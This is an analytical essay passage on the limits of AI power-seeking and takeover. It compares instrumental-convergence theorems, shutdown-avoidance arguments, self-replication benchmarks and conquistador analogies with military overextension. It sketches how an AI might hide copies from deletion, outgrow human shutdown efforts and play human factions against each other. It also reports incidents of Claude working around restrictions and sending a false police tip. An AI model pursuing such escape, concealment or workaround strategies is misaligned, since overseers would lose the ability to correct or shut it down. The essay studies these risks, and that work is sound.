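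They illustrate this with a toy universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit gives it one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose it cares about a region of ten 0s and is indifferent to another region of ten bits. If it uses only the first region, it can burn five bits to turn the other five into 1s. If it burns the second region instead, it can turn all ten bits in the first into 1s. It therefore burns the second region, because this doubles its score.

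This result would change if each additional bit in the second region took more energy to reach and guard. If the first took 0.15 units, the second 0.3, and so on, the seventh would take 1.05 units and yield only one. The agent would never have a reason to burn more than six, so at least four would survive. This does not contradict the theorems, because burning the seventh bit causes a permanent net loss of energy and so is not a cheap lunch.

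The model leaves out most of what makes an army pass its culminating point. Its agent knows exactly what each action will do, so it never advances too far by mistake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that they can include other agents only by assuming that their agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions where the others live. An agent with this much foresight may stop growing or deliberately give something up, but nobody can surprise it with a counterattack.

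They discuss whether the real Earth would be worth stripping. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds about another 10⁸ joules in living matter. They argue that richer supplies elsewhere in space would not protect the Earth, because an agent could take both. This is correct if taking the Earth uses less energy than it yields. By their figures, though, the living matter holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Most of the energy would arrive gradually as sunlight, so the agent would have to hold the land to collect it.

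They similarly conclude that an agent indifferent to people will trade with them as long as it gains more that way than by force. They think this could protect people only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### When more power is not clearly better

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks a more general question, without assuming anything about regions or supplies. He models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent has more power at a given point when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over the outcomes. Since nobody knows what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its goals at random, without favouring any outcome.

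If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. It may also accept some risk to get there. Suppose its present prospects are worth *u*, the more powerful position is worth *w*, and failure is worth 0. Then it should take the risk if the chance of failure is less than:

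1 − *u*/*w*

An agent whose prospects are worth 0.2 should accept up to an 80% chance of failure for a position worth 1. If its prospects are already worth 0.9, it should accept no more than 10%.

Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict what a random agent will do in such cases. For example, an agent might face five possible outcomes and have to choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other four with a 25% chance each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to about 43%, which leaves the others at about 14% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other four prefers the first position, because it is certain to be satisfied there. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 43% instead of 25%.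 It is therefore impossible to say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

This matters for expansion because an agent can gain resources while losing power. A general 750 km into enemy country may hold much more land than he did at the frontier, but if all his troops are guarding the road or facing the enemy, he has lost freedom of action. In Tarsney's terms, his set of options may have shrunk. An AI that must use all its computing power to defend its computers would be in the same position. Tarsney calls power's link to resources "more tenuous" than its links to survival and information, because it depends on the assumption that resources help with any goal at all.

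Tarsney's result is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of getting almost absolute power, meaning that it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would value that position very highly and would be tempted to seek it unless its existing prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious downsides. In a world where many powerful agents hold each other in check, he thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value.

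*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily, in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice becomes much more complicated. An AI that could win outright would be like Clausewitz's attacker who overthrows his enemy before his strength runs out, and would never have to hold a half-finished conquest.

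### From seeking power to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue power. He then adds a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something such as power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

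Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might likewise refuse to sacrifice most of them for more power. The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares allows for this, since it no longer applies once the agent cares more about a region than about what it could gain elsewhere. But such an agent may still interfere with the region. In their toy universe, it rearranges the region to suit its own values and burns what is left over. Thorstad's claim also differs from the claim that an AI would expand without limit, since an AI could stop growing long after it had disempowered everyone, or spread through empty space without harming anybody.

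A common argument for catastrophic pursuit is that developers may train an AI to want the wrong thing. In one experiment Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect the keys for their own sake. He accepts that such mistakes happen but doubts that they would make an AI willing to disempower humanity. Modern language models understand a great deal about what people want. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. This shows the model understood the problem, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a long task.

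Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, the theorem is that under most ways of assigning rewards to states of the world, an agent does best by keeping its options open. An agent that has been shut down has only one option left, so under most of them it also does best by staying on. For example, if shutdown is one of three possible states and the agent is equally likely to want any one of them most, it will avoid shutdown two times out of three.

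Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would now go into Dreamland. Either this gives designers an easy way to make AIs harmless, or a clever agent would see that these states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. He also objects that training does not pick goals at random, just as most people are not likely to rob an old lady merely because there are many ways to rob her and few ways to help her across the street.

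The best reply is that society can have good reason to prevent a disaster without being sure it will happen. Tarsney writes that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to show that catastrophic pursuit is likely, but this does not show that it is unlikely. Dreamland refutes only the counting argument and does not affect the case of an AI that has a known goal and an easy way to take what it needs.

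However, the reply does not give a probability. Tarsney adds that the most interesting probability would be that of an AI seeking power when it has only a limited chance of success and would suffer badly if it failed. That probability depends on the burdens expansion places on an AI, and many of the burdens that limit armies, empires and firms would be different for it.

### Distance and delay

Software is much easier to move than an army. An AI whose files take up two terabytes can send a complete copy of itself to another continent in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. None of the copy is used up on the way, and the sender keeps the original, so the limits on how far wagons and trucks can carry supplies don't apply.

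A copy of an AI still needs a suitable computer when it arrives, with chips, electricity and cooling. An AI that wants more of these than others have already built must wait for factories and power stations to be built and equipment to be shipped. The limit on its expansion therefore comes mostly at the destination. Wohlstetter reached a similar conclusion about American supplies, which could cross an ocean cheaply but then get stuck in the harbour.

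Signals also take time to travel, although the delay hardly matters on Earth. Marchetti and Ausubel thought that an empire could extend about fourteen days' travel from its capital. Light takes just over four hours to reach Neptune, so by that rule one AI could govern every planet around the Sun, but not the nearest star, which is more than a hundred times too far away.

But an AI that thinks faster than a person has more to decide while it waits. The next table shows how long the one-way delay would seem to an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast.

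| Destination | One-way delay | Equivalent for an AI thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Other side of the Earth, by cable | 0.1 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | About 21 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | About 15 days |
| Neptune | 4.2 hours | About 174 days |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | About 4,200 years |

To an AI that thinks much faster than people, a message to Mars at its farthest would seem to take slightly longer than messages took to reach the edges of the Roman or Persian empire. Faster thinking therefore shrinks the region that an AI can control from one place. How much this matters depends on how fast conditions change in distant places. A mine on Mars may need few urgent decisions, while a battle against another AI would need many.

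### Holding software and holding machines

An AI can leave copies of itself in many places without guarding them, because each copy is a file. Omohundro expects it to spread them out so that one accident cannot destroy them all. If an AI has ten hidden copies, and each independently has an even chance of being found and deleted, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024.

That calculation assumes that people find each copy independently. If all ten run on software with the same flaw, one update could remove them together. With a 20% chance of such an update, the chance of losing every copy is at least 20%, however many there are. Clausewitz's invader could likewise lose garrisons in twenty towns at once if the enemy cut the one road that supplied them.

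A stored copy of an AI cannot earn money, plan or defend itself until it runs, and running uses electricity and processing time that somebody may notice. An AI could therefore lose nearly all its ability to act while being almost impossible to destroy. An army's survival is much more closely tied to its ability to act.

Machines are hard to hold. A data centre cannot move, it depends on outside supplies of electricity and cooling, and its parts wear out. An AI that seized one would have something like a long line of communication to protect, because the owner could cut the power from miles away. It would also need people or robots to make repairs and, eventually, to keep other people out. If it rented the machines legally, the owner and the police would do most of the guarding. An AI is therefore likely to expand further by purchase than by force, at least until people object.

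### Copies as subordinates

In Williamson's model, a large firm loses some of the leader's intentions at every layer of management. An AI could use copies of itself as managers, and they would start with its goals and knowledge. If 99.9% of the intended work survived each layer instead of 90%, more than 99% would survive nine layers. An organisation of copies could then grow far beyond the size at which a human firm becomes hard to run.

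Copies of an AI may diverge as they learn different things or as someone alters one of them. Omohundro notes that a copy would usually still want to preserve itself, since it is more certain of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the others'. It might then keep resources for its own defence that the group could have used better. Even exact copies conflict from the start if their goal refers to themselves. For example, copies of a chess robot would compete with one another if each wanted to win as many games as it personally could.

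An AI could reduce drift by comparing copies regularly and restoring any that had changed. This would take time and bandwidth, and would erase useful things the copies had learned. Correcting drift gets much harder with distance, because a copy near another star could change for years before anyone could restore it.

### Whether anyone would respond in time

People who notice an AI gathering resources can cut its access, and they need much less coordination than the neighbours of a rising empire, because a company that runs an AI on its own computers can act alone. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal,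 but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is an example of people narrowing an AI's access after a problem, though the incidents are not evidence that Claude was seeking power.

The same episode shows that people can be slow to notice. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

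If an AI were growing quickly, two months could decide the outcome. Suppose it starts with 100 machines and doubles that number every ten days, while people can shut down 100 machines a day once they begin. The AI adds about 7% a day, so people can shrink it only while it has fewer than about 1,400 machines, a size it passes after 38 days. If people begin on day 30, when it has 800 machines, they can eliminate it, but by day 60 it has 6,400 and adds more than 400 a day, so they can only slow its growth.

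In reality, the AI would run short of machines it could easily get, and people could increase their efforts. But the example shows how the same response can reverse an expansion at one time and only slow it at another.

People might also see the expansion and be unable or unwilling to stop it. An AI that runs a hospital or a power grid is hard to switch off without harming the people who rely on it. It may offer some governments or companies a share of its gains, as rising states have done with their neighbours. Other AIs could help check it, but they face the same choice between balancing against it and bandwagoning with it, and each owner may hope that somebody else will take on the burden.

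A rational AI would avoid some of the mistakes that lead generals to advance too far. It has no reason to continue a failing expansion because of the resources it has already used, and its copies need not give it flattering reports. But it can still misjudge how others will react. Suppose ten AIs each expand as far as they estimate is safe, and their estimates are independent and follow the same normal distribution around the true limit. The most optimistic of the ten will overestimate the limit by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. It will also expand the most, so the largest expansion is more likely than a typical one to go past the limit.

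Experiments can measure some of the abilities involved. In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on 86 tasks covering getting resources, copying out a model's files, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions. The models could rent computers but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

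Those models are now well behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence of current abilities. *RepliBench* also does not test for a culminating point. A suitable experiment would let an agent choose how far to expand, make its holdings increasingly hard to keep, and give an opponent a chance to retake them. It would record whether the agent stopped in time.

### What the conquistadors gained from each victory

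An AI that started with very few resources might still acquire a great many if each gain made the next one easier. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that this is more plausible than it sounds, using three conquests of the early sixteenth century as evidence.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor, and ruled through him and later through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology and greater diplomatic skill and experience,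 and he thinks an AI would not need overwhelming superiority either.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. Cortés's army grew at least 160-fold in 25 months, equivalent to doubling about every three and a half months.

The growth was not smooth. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán rose against the Spaniards and besieged them in the palace, and Cortés had to fight his way out with heavy losses. He had gone further than he could hold and suffered the kind of reverse Clausewitz described. He then took shelter in the city of Tlaxcala, allied with its people and launched a general uprising, so a large part of his army joined him after the defeat.

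In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter suggested that a newly conquered region is a net drain on the conqueror, or close to it, for about a generation, because troops have to stay there. Someone replied that Cortés used native armies against neighbouring states almost as soon as he had beaten the Aztecs. Another participant pointed out that the local peoples were already enemies and were looking for allies against one another. The first commenter concluded that an invader can find support in each new place without much help from its earlier conquests.

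Tlaxcala's help after the retreat fits the explanation from local rivalries, and the later expeditions fit the claim that conquests supply troops for more conquests. If an AI's gains build on each other, an early lead could grow very large, but if its success depends on finding divided opponents, it might do well in one place and fail in the next, where people are united.

Cortés also could not simply command his allies. Spaniards made up at most slightly over 1% of the final army, and some of the cities that had joined him later deserted. The Spaniards gained control of the whole region only by breaking treaties with their allies afterwards. Kokotajlo suggests that AIs might advance similarly, by advising one human faction against another, and end up ruling both. In that case, the AI would be most vulnerable while its human partners could still leave.

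Disease is the main objection to using these cases. Smallpox was spreading through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption in response, but he dropped this limit after reading three long histories. Afonso's conquests are his best evidence, because they involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso took only ports, which he could hold from the sea with few troops. He never had to control the large states inland, so his success is weak evidence that a small force can hold a continent.

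The choice of cases may also make conquest look easier than it was. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve other parties had wandered the Americas, found little, and starved or otherwise died. He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. Another commenter estimated that large premodern empires tended to level off at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols passed 100 million and then split within a generation. These rough figures suggest that even conquests whose gains supported further conquest ran into limits.

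### Spreading between the stars

Empty space has no population to control and, as far as anyone knows, no neighbours to form a coalition. Bostrom thought that a superintelligent AI without rivals could colonise much of the observable universe with little more than the resources needed to build one successful self-copying probe. The probe would build others from local materials, and those would build more.

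*Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, proposes taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun and using the energy to launch self-copying probes towards other galaxies. The launches would use about six hours of the Sun's total output. The plan depends on machines that nobody has built, especially probes that can survive for millions of years and then reproduce reliably. But if they worked, the resources used would be tiny compared with those the probes could reach.

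Even this expansion would slow in percentage terms. If the frontier moves outward at a constant speed, the volume inside it grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate after *t* years is 3/*t* a year. That is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years, although the amount added each year keeps rising. Eventually the expansion of the universe would carry the remaining galaxies out of reach, and growth would stop without any opponent having driven it back.

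The astronomer Milan Ćirković disputes that advanced civilisations would want to keep expanding. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads as widely as it can, with a "city-state", which stays compact and makes better use of what it has. He argues that people expect empires partly because human history and biology have accustomed them to expansion. A civilisation of machines might have no growing population to settle and might care more about efficient computing. Signal delay is another reason to stay compact, since widely separated computers cannot work closely together.

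This is a plausible account of what some AIs would prefer, but an AI could use every joule efficiently and still want more. Ćirković's argument also has to apply to nearly every civilisation, because a single one that preferred to expand could fill a galaxy even if the others did not. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that if expansion is so easy, it is harder to explain why nobody has reached the Earth. Perhaps there are no other civilisations close enough, or expansion is harder than it looks, or those that could expand choose not to.

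Whether distant colonies would count as the AI's own resources depends on its goal. An AI that wanted a better computer at home would gain very little from a galaxy a million light years away, because the first results would take at least a million years to come back. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would benefit even if its probes sent nothing back, as long as they kept making paperclips, but it could never check whether most of the probes still did.
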